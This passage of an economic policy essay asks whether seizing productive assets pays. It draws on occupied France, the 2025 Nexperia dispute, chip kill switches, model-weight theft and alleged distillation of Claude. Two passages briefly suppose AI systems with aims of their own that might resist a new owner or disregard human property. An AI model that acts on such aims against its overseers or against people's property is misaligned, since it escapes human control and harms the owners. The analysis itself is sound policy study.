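The occupation covered only part of 1940 and 1944, so the first and last percentages understate how heavy the payments were while they lasted. The GDP figures omit the large black market, which makes all the percentages too high. But the payments exclude goods that the Germans requisitioned without the French state compensating the owners, which makes the percentages too low. These errors do not change the general picture.

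Adjusted for inflation, the payments totalled 111 per cent of France's 1939 GDP. Germany's own reparations between 1923 and 1931 totalled 83 per cent of one year's output, and Germany borrowed more abroad than it paid and then defaulted. France had no foreign lenders. Occhino and colleagues estimate that the payments were equivalent to cutting French consumption by 16 per cent for twenty years. The published version of their study, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2008), treats the labour draft and falling real wages as additional burdens. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) quotes their judgement that France probably reached the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact".

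The owners of French firms mostly kept their title, and some did well. German orders and the cheap franc gave them good reason to sell to Germany. When Vichy proposed a heavy tax on the profits from these exports, the Germans objected and the rate stayed low. Taxpayers, workers whose pay lagged behind prices, and savers who bought government bonds bore the cost instead. Inflation after the liberation wiped out much of the value of those bonds, as inflation in Japan did for landlords in the same decade. Even under this severe occupation, owning a factory could be safer than holding government debt.

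### How much a captured economy is worth

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, the political scientist Peter Liberman (1996) studied what conquerors gained from the German occupations of both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless invaders can profit from conquering industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing the population to collaborate.

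His measure, cumulativity, is the rate at which a conqueror extracts resources from a captured economy, divided by the rate at which it mobilises its own:

cumulativity = share of captured output extracted ÷ share of home output mobilised

Cumulativity is the share of a captive economy's output that the conqueror obtains, divided by the share of its own output that it puts into the war. If both shares are 60 per cent, cumulativity is 100 per cent, and the captured economy is as useful as an equal amount of home territory. If the conqueror still puts in 60 per cent of its own output but obtains only 30 per cent of the captive's, cumulativity is 50 per cent. If Germany was mobilising 65 per cent of its own output, a round figure chosen only for illustration, French payments give a cumulativity of 57 per cent for 1942 and 85 per cent for 1943. Liberman concludes overall that a vassal is worth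 at least half as much as a committed ally, which he regards as a cautious estimate.

How much a conqueror gains depends on the size of the captured economy as well as the share it takes. Taking half of an economy whose output has shrunk from 100 to 40 yields 20, while taking 40 per cent of one that still produces 80 yields 32. War communism resembled the first case and occupied France the second, although French output also fell sharply.

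Liberman thinks conquest does not pay when the occupier cares more about strategic aims than revenue, lacks the will to be ruthless, or leaves before a policy of developing the territory can produce results, or when the territory is too poor. The last condition implies that advanced economies are easier to exploit, the opposite of what Angell's argument would suggest. A rich society gives its occupier more means of control, and its people have stronger reasons to cooperate. A machinist needs wages to buy bread, whereas a peasant can eat his own grain. Russia was the poorest of the great powers in 1913, with 77 per cent of its workers in farming. When its peasants stopped producing for the state, they could survive, at least until the harvests failed.

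Scherner and White, in *Paying for Hitler's War*, likewise find that Germany mobilised the richer occupied countries more thoroughly than the poor ones. By 1943 half of the French workforce was working for the German war effort. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, but Denmark delivered only about a tenth. Denmark was not a poor country, and Scherner and White attribute the difference to politics.

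Money from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. The historian Götz Aly put the share at 70 per cent, which would mean that the conquests nearly paid for the war. Tooze, in *Solicitous dictatorship. The political economy of authoritarianism*, shows that Aly reached this figure by treating the German state's borrowing from Germans as no burden on them, since defeated enemies were supposed to repay it later. But the war had to be fought with resources available at the time, and German savers provided some of them. Counting their savings as a German contribution lowers the foreign share to 25 to 28 per cent. Tooze concludes that even the Nazi leaders did not expect conquest to cover its own costs.

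Tooze and Liberman can both be right. Germany spent far more on the war than it collected from the countries it occupied, but exploiting France was very profitable once Germany held it. That profit matters more to an owner than the overall loss, because he has already lost his income by the time the conqueror goes bankrupt. It matters even more when a government seizes assets at home, because the government has no war to pay for first.

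### Why France kept producing

Unlike the Bolsheviks, who destroyed the organisation of the firms they took, the Germans left French firms' organisation in place. French managers kept running their firms, banks kept lending, and firms that delivered orders were paid in money that still bought something, though less each year. German officials needed to control the government, the exchange rate and the orders, but they did not have to learn how to run a French aircraft factory. French officials did much of the remaining administration. Occhino and colleagues note that this collaboration kept the cost of extraction low. Much of the French political class chose to collaborate because they expected direct German rule to be worse.

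Human-held networks therefore gave less protection than they seem to. Staff can withdraw from a firm only if they have somewhere to go and a way to support themselves, and an occupier who controls the whole country can remove both. A consulting partner whose firm changes hands today can join a competitor, but a French engineer's alternatives in 1942 were unemployment or forced labour in Germany.

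People still withheld some of their output. Clandestine production made up 20 to 25 per cent of farm output in the Netherlands, which kept a good deal of food out of German hands. The labour draft provoked more serious opposition, and Tooze identifies demands for workers as the main material cause of resistance. Neither clandestine farming nor opposition to the draft came close to making the occupation unprofitable.

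The occupied economies give some support to Brooks's view that a conqueror would gain much less from an economy that depends on invention and dispersed supply chains. Weapons and coal are easy to count, so a German inspector could tell whether a French factory had met its quota. Germany also controlled or dominated most of the continent, including many of the suppliers and customers of the firms it exploited. No single conqueror is likely to control the whole supply chain for advanced chips. But none of Liberman's cases really tests Brooks's claim, because no army has occupied a modern knowledge economy for several years.

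### If no workers need coercing

In Russia and France alike, the taker's gain was limited by the people it needed. They had to eat. They could also hide output, work slowly or take up arms, and the taker had to pay for police and officials to prevent it. A simple sum shows how much the first of these limits matters. Write Y for what an economy produces, S for what its workers must consume to keep working, and D for the cost of repairs and energy. The most that a taker can extract year after year is

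maximum extraction = Y − S − D

With invented values of 100 for Y, 40 for S and 10 for D, the limit is 50. In an economy where machines do all the work, S falls to zero and the limit rises to 90. People still need food, but feeding them no longer keeps the factories running, so a ruthless taker could seize their share too.

Machines that follow whoever holds the controls would also need less policing than workers, who can strike, flee or hide a quarter of the harvest. A government could run a seized factory without persuading its engineers to stay, and an army could occupy one without setting up a collaborating government like Vichy. This assumes that the new owner has the access codes and spare parts the machines need, and that the AI systems have no aims of their own that would lead them to resist.

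Former owners would be in a weaker position too. The German occupiers had little respect for property in general, but they left French industrialists with their title and profits because they needed working firms and could not easily replace the people who ran them. If AI systems could run the same factories, owners could lose that bargaining power, and a future occupier would have less reason to leave them in place. The occupier would still have an incentive to buy from owners where seizing the asset would disrupt supplies or alarm investors.

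The threat of violence might still deter AI systems from seizing human property. Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP interview, doubts that AI systems would have much reason to respect the property of people who produce nothing. Assadi answers that weak groups can harm a stronger one, as insurgents often have, and that people might still destroy things the AI systems value. Filan adds that very rich AI systems would have more for people to destroy, though both men accept that better security might protect it. Assadi says he has no strong view on this, and he rests his case for human property on other grounds.

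The historical record gives only modest support to the idea that the threat of sabotage restrains a taker. The revolts at Kronstadt and Tambov forced the Bolsheviks to change policy, but Russia was poor and the state depended on peasants for food and on sailors for defence. Resistance in Western Europe did not stop Germany from extracting a large share of output for four years. A population that the taker did not need to feed, employ or recruit could resist only through destruction, and the taker could respond by keeping people away from the machines.

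## A chipmaker taken over by a government: Nexperia

Brooks argued that a captured factory may make only one part of a product whose other parts come from abroad. A dispute that began in September 2025 over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia comes close to testing that claim, though it involved a government and a court rather than an army.

Nexperia makes simple chips for things like car brakes and electric windows. The chips sell for fractions of a penny each, and the company ships more than 110 billion products a year. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought Nexperia in 2019. Factories mostly in Germany and Britain make the wafers, thin discs of silicon that each carry many chips. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut the wafers into individual chips, package them and test them.

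### From the minister's order to a divided company

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act. The law dates from 1952, and no minister had used it before, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Karremans gave his reasons two weeks later in a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He wrote that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech, was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that he owned. The minister's order under the Act allowed him, for up to a year, to block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future in Europe.

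The day after the order, several Nexperia directors went to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run. After a hearing on 7 October, the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a casting vote and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) denies responsibility for those measures, although the state joined the case to explain its order.

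China had already responded on 4 October by requiring Nexperia's Chinese sites to obtain a licence for exports. When Karremans acted, the United States had just extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, which included Wingtech. Karremans said that he had acted on no other country's instructions, but the timing led China to see a coordinated move under American pressure, according to IO+'s summary of a reconstruction by the newspaper NRC.

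The shortage came within weeks. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Nissan and Honda cut production, and the German supplier Bosch reduced working hours at its factories. Bosch and three other suppliers were days from halting some production when China let exports resume in November, after a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. The research institute Bruegel notes that the Netherlands kept the right to reinstate it.

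The suspension did not return control of Nexperia to Wingtech, because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation. Its summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, cites a carelessly handled conflict of interest and signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues. These are grounds for doubt, but the court has not yet found mismanagement. Karremans's claim that European wafer production would soon have disappeared without his order also remains untested.

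By November 2026 the two sides were suing each other in both countries. Wingtech, which is claiming 8 billion yuan, had Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries frozen, according to Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026). On 11 November the Dutch court confirmed that the officials it had appointed could look for investors, and it ordered Wingtech not to obstruct them. Wingtech says it could be fined up to €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech also says the officials want it to keep the Chinese companies and accept a minority stake in the rest, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny that they are trying to expropriate Wingtech or preparing to divide Nexperia. In TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026), the interim chief executive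 says Wingtech should be compensated if the two parts do not reunite.

### What the Dutch measures covered

In a second letter with the same title, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs (2025) said that the order was not a takeover and gave the state only a supervisory role. The court went further, and Wingtech can no longer outvote anyone at Nexperia's shareholder meetings. The court says it has expropriated nothing, because Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares, but Wingtech has lost control without payment. The court calls the arrangement temporary, though it has lasted more than a year.

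Dutch authority over the voting shares did not extend to the whole business.

| Part of the business | Who has run it since October 2025 | What it lacked after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters and patents | Court-approved managers | Obedience from the Chinese units |
| Wafer factories in Europe | Court-approved managers | Enough packaging capacity |
| Packaging in Malaysia and the Philippines | Court-approved managers | Room for the work once done in China |
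| Packaging plant in Dongguan, China | Local managers aligned with Wingtech | European wafers, and at first export licences |

Most of Nexperia's finished chips came from its Chinese business, which the Dutch did not control. The head of that business puts Dongguan's share of shipments before the dispute at about 70 per cent in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Caixin Global (2025) reports that China made 80 per cent of Nexperia's chips. The two figures may count different things, but both imply that the court-approved managers began with the capacity to finish between a fifth and a third of the usual output. They also had the wafer factories, the patents and many customers, and could sell unpackaged wafers to buyers who arranged the finishing themselves, so Li Xing, a Chinese professor of international relations, exaggerated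 in telling Reuters that the Dutch "only took over an office building". A fair guess is that between a quarter and a half of the firm's value survived in Dutch hands in the autumn of 2025, and more a year later.

The Dutch government wanted a secure supply of chips, but the first result was the kind of shortage that the act exists to prevent. Wingtech's shares lost more than 70 per cent of their value between January and mid-November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The Dutch treasury gained none of that value. Other troubles may have contributed to the fall, but it fits Nouvel's point that interference with control can destroy private wealth without creating public wealth.

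### People, permits and parts

The Dutch managers needed people in Dongguan to follow their orders, but they refused. The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ* quotes a notice allowing employees to reject any outside instruction that the Chinese company's legal representative had not approved. In its *Update on company developments* (2025), Nexperia accuses the local managers of taking the corporate seals, which authorise documents in China, and of telling customers to pay into new bank accounts.

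This protection would disappear in a plant without staff. If engineers in Nijmegen had held the passwords to an automated factory in Dongguan, they could have kept it running or shut it down remotely, but they still could not have got its chips through Chinese customs. The export licence requirement, which caused most of the damage to carmakers, depended on where the plant stood and would have worked just as well against an automated factory.

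Each side also depended on the other for parts. Headquarters sent wafers directly to China throughout October, then stopped, blaming the Chinese units' refusal to pay. Those units found other suppliers. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), a report in a state newspaper, relays the company's claim that it reached mass production on larger wafers less than eleven months after losing its European ones. By November 2026 the Chinese business claimed a local supply chain for its whole range, though *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (ABC Color, 2026) adds that it was still moving existing products to that chain. These are a litigant's own claims. But according to Wingtech's account in The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*, the Dutch side alleges in its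 lawsuit that the Chinese units built an independent chain and now compete directly with the Dutch business, so they probably did rebuild their supply.

Carmakers also adapted, with a workaround that Lawfare dates to January 2026. S&P Global Mobility explains that Nexperia mostly makes standard parts, which Infineon and several other companies can also supply, but manufacturers had to test and approve each substitute, which could take up to a year. So for simple chips, dependence on a supplier gave leverage only for months.

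How much that delay matters depends on how long the asset will remain useful. Suppose that an asset has T years of useful life left and that its new holder needs d years to replace a missing supplier. It produces a fraction a of its normal output during those years and a fraction b afterwards. Ignoring the cost of the replacement,

surviving share = (d × a + (T − d) × b) ÷ T

Here are three invented cases, with b at 0.8 in each.

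| Asset | T | d | a | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory for simple chips | 15 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| Data centre, partly disrupted | 4 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Data centre, fully disabled | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.20 |

With the costs assumed at the start for the farm and the consulting firm, a taker gains when more than 30 per cent of the asset's value survives. A year's disruption would therefore not protect the factory, and even three years of partial disruption would not protect the data centre. The taker would lose only in the case of the complete stoppage. AI hardware ages quickly, which helps its owner, because if a taker needs three years to get it working again, it will have lost most of its value.

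### A factory or data centre without staff

An advanced chip factory would be hard to keep running after a capture, even if it had no workers who could walk out. Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable because they need constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and diagnosis. Later that year, Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators that nobody would need to blow the factories up, since TSMC could not make advanced chips without equipment from companies such as ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Both men were describing dependence on suppliers, not a hidden switch.

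The evidence for a remote off switch is weaker. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, in *ASML and TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan*, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could shut down its EUV machines remotely. American officials had raised the question with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, so the claim is unconfirmed. Bloomberg also noted that the machines need regular servicing. Even without a switch, ASML could let the machines fail by withholding parts and engineers.

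Replacing such a machine would take much longer than replacing Nexperia's wafers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine after years of state-backed work, but that the machine had not yet produced a working chip.

A data centre is easier to keep running, because it needs electricity and cooling but no steady supply of chemicals. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 chips. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of them in a year, and a captor without spare parts would still have about three-quarters after three years. The real losses would be smaller, since many faulty chips work again after a restart. Withholding parts is therefore a slow way to punish whoever captures a data centre.

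Control of the electricity supply favours whoever controls the territory. A local government can cut power to a foreign-owned data centre, and if it seizes the data centre, the foreign owners cannot easily cut the power themselves.

Software keys offer faster protection. An owner can encrypt a model's files and keep the keys abroad, which makes the model unreadable, but the chips can still run other software. Protecting the hardware too would require chips that stop working without authorisation. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes one method. Each chip would do a set amount of computing and then stop until it received a new licence with a valid digital signature. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposed building in such controls. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that its chips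 had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. On Nvidia's account, anyone who seized those chips could have used them at once with electricity and their own software.

### Whose side the suppliers take

The Nexperia case shows that a supply disruption can hurt a government that takes over a company and still not help the owner. China's export block probably did much to make the Dutch minister retreat, but Wingtech did not regain its votes. The block was also controlled by the Chinese government, which had its own aims, and not by Wingtech. Owners whose home state controls nothing that the other government needs would have had no comparable leverage.

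A supplier who can disable a captured machine can also disable it while its lawful owner is using it. Managers in Nijmegen stopped sending wafers to Wingtech's plant, and a foreign government could order a chip company to withhold licences from any data centre it disliked. An owner who relies on such controls for protection has to trust the supplier and the supplier's government.

Automation might also shorten the protection that suppliers provide. Human engineers at Nexperia's Chinese business needed most of a year to replace simple wafers. AI systems good enough to run a factory without staff might find substitutes faster, though they would still have to build and test physical machines. The protection also depends on suppliers staying independent of one another. If whoever seized a factory also controlled the companies at every stage of production, as Germany largely did in occupied Europe,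 no independent supplier would be left to refuse it parts.

Networks of firms can therefore replace some of the protection that workers now give, mainly for advanced chip factories and mainly against foreign captors. They protect owners much less from their own government. If the Netherlands nationalised a data centre by statute and kept paying its bills, the chip company and the electricity supplier would have little reason to stop supplying it, and foreign governments might not object if all the former owners were Dutch.

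## AI models that can be copied

When a government seizes a data centre, the owner loses the use of it. The company whose AI model runs there may lose much less, because the same model can run in several places at once. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. Nexperia's Dutch managers needed the staff in Dongguan, but someone who copies a model can run it just as well without the staff of the company that trained it.

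A developer whose model is copied can still use it, but loses the income from being its only supplier. Suppose customers pay $12 billion a year for a model that costs $2 billion to run. If a second company gets a perfect copy and the two compete on price, the price falls towards the running cost. Customers then keep most of the other $10 billion, and neither company makes much profit. Multiplying an asset's value by its surviving share works for a farm, but it overstates what a copier can gain by selling a model, though not what an army can gain by using one.

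### Four routes to a copy

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Both companies had already given outsiders access to the weights. Later that year, Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* and proposed five levels of protection against them.

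Distillation copies part of a model's ability without access to its weights. The copier puts many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A distilled model can score close to the original on one test and far below it on another. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the answers of its R1 model, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives their scores. On a set of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97.3 per cent and the smallest copy, about a twenty-fifth of R1's size, scored 83.9 per cent. On hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent and the same copy scored 33.8 per cent.

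Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify the models. The developers cannot recall the copies afterward. Open-weight models can cost other developers as much income as a theft would, but those developers have no legal complaint if a rival gives away its own work.

Know-how also leaves with staff. Engineers who change jobs are allowed to take their general skills with them, but not their old employer's secrets. In 2024, American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Rivals can also learn a good deal without hiring anyone. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months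 of its release. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, made similar systems much easier to build, because the announcement included a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time to answer.

### What American developers allege

Most of the recent evidence about copying concerns distillation, and much of it comes from companies that say they are the victims. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

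| Company accused | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Date of the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | June 2026 |

The alleged Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, rivals can start copying a model almost as soon as it goes on sale.

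*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, and that on 30 September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. By then, three American security agencies had sided with the developers. According to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026), the agencies named the four companies in the table, along with StepFun and Z.ai.

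None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had answered publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. China's embassy in Washington denied the American government's accusations and said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*. By September, China was also threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

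The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for restrictions on selling chips to China. Their figures also count questions asked rather than ability gained. The security agencies, quoted by KEYT, call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much Chinese AI as a whole owes to distillation.

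Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. It guesses, with little confidence, that distillation lets a company reach a given level of capability with several times less computing. That would not close the gap with Anthropic, which in 2025 spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Large-scale copying is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that it explains most of the Chinese companies' progress.

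The American developers' claim to their models is also open to dispute. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that critics accuse the same companies of training on other people's data without permission.

### How far open models trail

Open-weight models, however they were made, show how soon anyone with enough hardware can have something close to the best. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compares them with closed models, whose weights stay private, on an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, measures only skill at cyberattacks.

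| Estimate | Ability measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| UK AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |

These figures show no clear trend. The gap on the general index grew by a month and UK AISI's cyber gap shrank, while Epoch AI's cyber estimate rests on different tests. The gap also depends on task length. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on short cyber exercises. On a simulated attack on a company network, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model nearly seven months older.

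The gap between open and closed models may be wider than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months could be nearly eight. UK AISI, by contrast, thinks its own method slightly underrates open models, because it did not tune its set-up to get the best out of them. It also warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. That month, UK AISI tested it jointly with CAISI, an American government body, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models.

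### What a lead is worth

A simple calculation turns months into money. Suppose that a model earns $10 billion a year above its running costs while nobody else offers anything as good, and nothing once a rival does. In its first year

exclusive income = $10 billion × (months until rivals catch up ÷ 12)

The developer earns about $3.3 billion if rivals catch up in four months and the full $10 billion if they take twelve. If the model cost $5 billion to train, the developer would lose money in the first case and earn twice the training cost in the second.

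scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that published lags usually measure how long ago the leaders were as good as the follower is now. This formula instead uses the number of months the follower will take to reach today's best model, because the owner's income depends on that. A follower that is four months behind and improves at half the leader's speed needs eight months, which would raise the exclusive income to $6.7 billion.

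Epoch AI's data show how far apart the two measures can be. Its four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A follower might improve faster than OpenAI did because it can copy, but it would have to improve about twice as fast to gain 8 points in four months.

A developer keeps some of its income after a rival catches up, because some customers stay out of habit or to avoid the trouble of switching. But past revenue is weak evidence of how many will stay, because open models have only recently become good enough to tempt them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody did economically valuable work with the open model R1 in 2025. They consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both released in the summer of 2026, capable of many of the coding and other tasks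 that had lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

### The case that leaders stay ahead

If a leading developer releases a better model whenever rivals catch up, it always has the best product on the market and collects the $10 billion every year, minus the cost of the new models. The next table continues the invented example, with amounts in billions of dollars a year.

| Months until rivals catch up | New models needed a year | Left if each costs 2 | Left if each costs 4 |
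|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Fast copying makes a lead expensive to maintain, but a developer with enough money may still find it worth having. Epoch AI thinks that computing power mostly determines who leads. Companies with more of it can run more experiments and pay for better researchers. A follower that learns a new method on the day of its release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps advancing. Leaders can also use more of their best AI systems to speed up their own research. Epoch AI doubts that the gap between American and Chinese developers will narrow much in the next two or three years, though it admits that its evidence is limited. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening.

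A developer can also protect its lead by keeping its strongest model for its own use or selling it only to customers it trusts, though it gives up sales by doing so. In the invented example, suppose vetted customers would pay $6 billion a year above running costs, and rivals who cannot query the model need nine months to match it. The developer then earns $4.5 billion before rivals catch up, more than the $3.3 billion it would earn by selling to everyone and losing its lead in four months.

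Forethought doubts that a whole country could stay so disciplined. Its companies would compete to sell abroad, and each sale would help foreigners learn. Stopping this would take a large government effort and cost the country income, and spies and hackers would still be hard to keep out. Forethought calls these ideas tentative, but if they are right, a single company can keep secrets more easily than a country of competing companies.

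If the leading developers do stay ahead, most of the value lies in their ability to keep producing better models rather than in any one model. A government that seized the weights would have the best model in the world for only a few months, unless it also kept the researchers and the supply of new chips. Dependence on skilled people has long protected owners from seizure, but this protection weakens as AI systems take over the research.

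Talent is hard to buy today. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has been far more successful. Investors often cannot tell who is gifted until those people have produced results, and then they all pursue the same few. On one view, AI that can replace human workers removes this difficulty, because anyone with enough hardware can copy an AI star researcher.

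Others can run copies of an AI researcher only if its developer sells access to it, publishes its weights or loses control of them. If everyone can hire the same researcher, access alone gives no one an advantage, and whoever can afford to run the most copies comes out ahead.

### Where the income goes when models are cheap

When copying makes a product cheap, buyers have more to spend on the things they need to use it. Running a model takes computers, electricity and a site connected to the grid, which nobody can copy like a file. A hospital's records or a bank's transaction history also make a model more useful, but competitors could copy them, so they stay valuable only while they stay private. Brand and habit may keep customers with a familiar supplier even at a higher price.

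Customers are already sensitive to price. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes the head of the software company Kong, who says use of open models has surged because the leading models are "too expensive". The chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

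UK AISI found a similar gap in one comparison. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at advertised prices and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents. The gap was much smaller in another comparison, where Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. V4-Pro did worse than Opus 4.5 on the long simulated attack, so customers with difficult work still have a reason to pay more.

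The owners of ordinary equipment could gain too. Forethought imagines American AI systems telling workers in German factories how to build better machines. A single American supplier could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain, but if several compete, the German owners might keep most of it. If the advice added $100 million a year to a factory's output and cost $10 million to provide, a monopolist could charge almost $100 million. Competition would push the fee down towards $10 million and leave the factory's owner with up to $90 million.

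Cheap models therefore move wealth towards data centres, power stations and other things that are as easy to find and tax as farmland. Advanced chip plants may have some protection against capture because they depend on foreign suppliers, but power stations and factory sites have much less. As models get cheaper, people who own the hardware could become both richer and more exposed to compulsory transfer.

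### Backups and deletion

The same ease of copying can protect an owner. Unlike a landlord, whose land cannot be copied, a developer can store an encrypted copy of its model's weights abroad. If a government seizes its data centre, the developer can rent computers elsewhere and keep serving its customers there. It would still lose the building and the chips, which may be worth a great deal.

The developer can also delete the copy in the data centre before the taker gets hold of it. This threat is more credible than a citizen's threat to use a kill switch, because a developer with a backup loses almost nothing by deleting the local copy and stops the taker from becoming a competitor. It would want to delete the copy even if it had no reputation to defend.

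This works only if the developer acts first. Someone who secretly copies the weights, or who arrives before anyone has given the order, keeps the model permanently. Backups also add risk, because each one gives thieves another target and puts the model within reach of another government. Copies that could act and earn for themselves would be even harder to track.

A developer has fewer ways to protect its model from its own government. The state can forbid it to send weights abroad, order its staff to preserve the files and arrest those who refuse. If the state seizes the developer's building and model, and a court later rules the seizure unlawful, the court can return the building but cannot be sure that officials have kept no copy of the model. The developer would have to settle for compensation, and the amount would depend on how many months of exclusive income the court thought the developer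 had lost.

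## Proposals to give the public shares in AI companies

A legislature can take part of an AI company without seizing its files, buildings or staff, by ordering it to issue new shares to the state. A developer may delete a model before a government reaches it, but shareholders cannot delete or hide their shares. In 2026 American politicians and AI companies proposed several share transfers, ranging from a gift of 5 per cent to a compulsory transfer of half.

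### Sanders's bill

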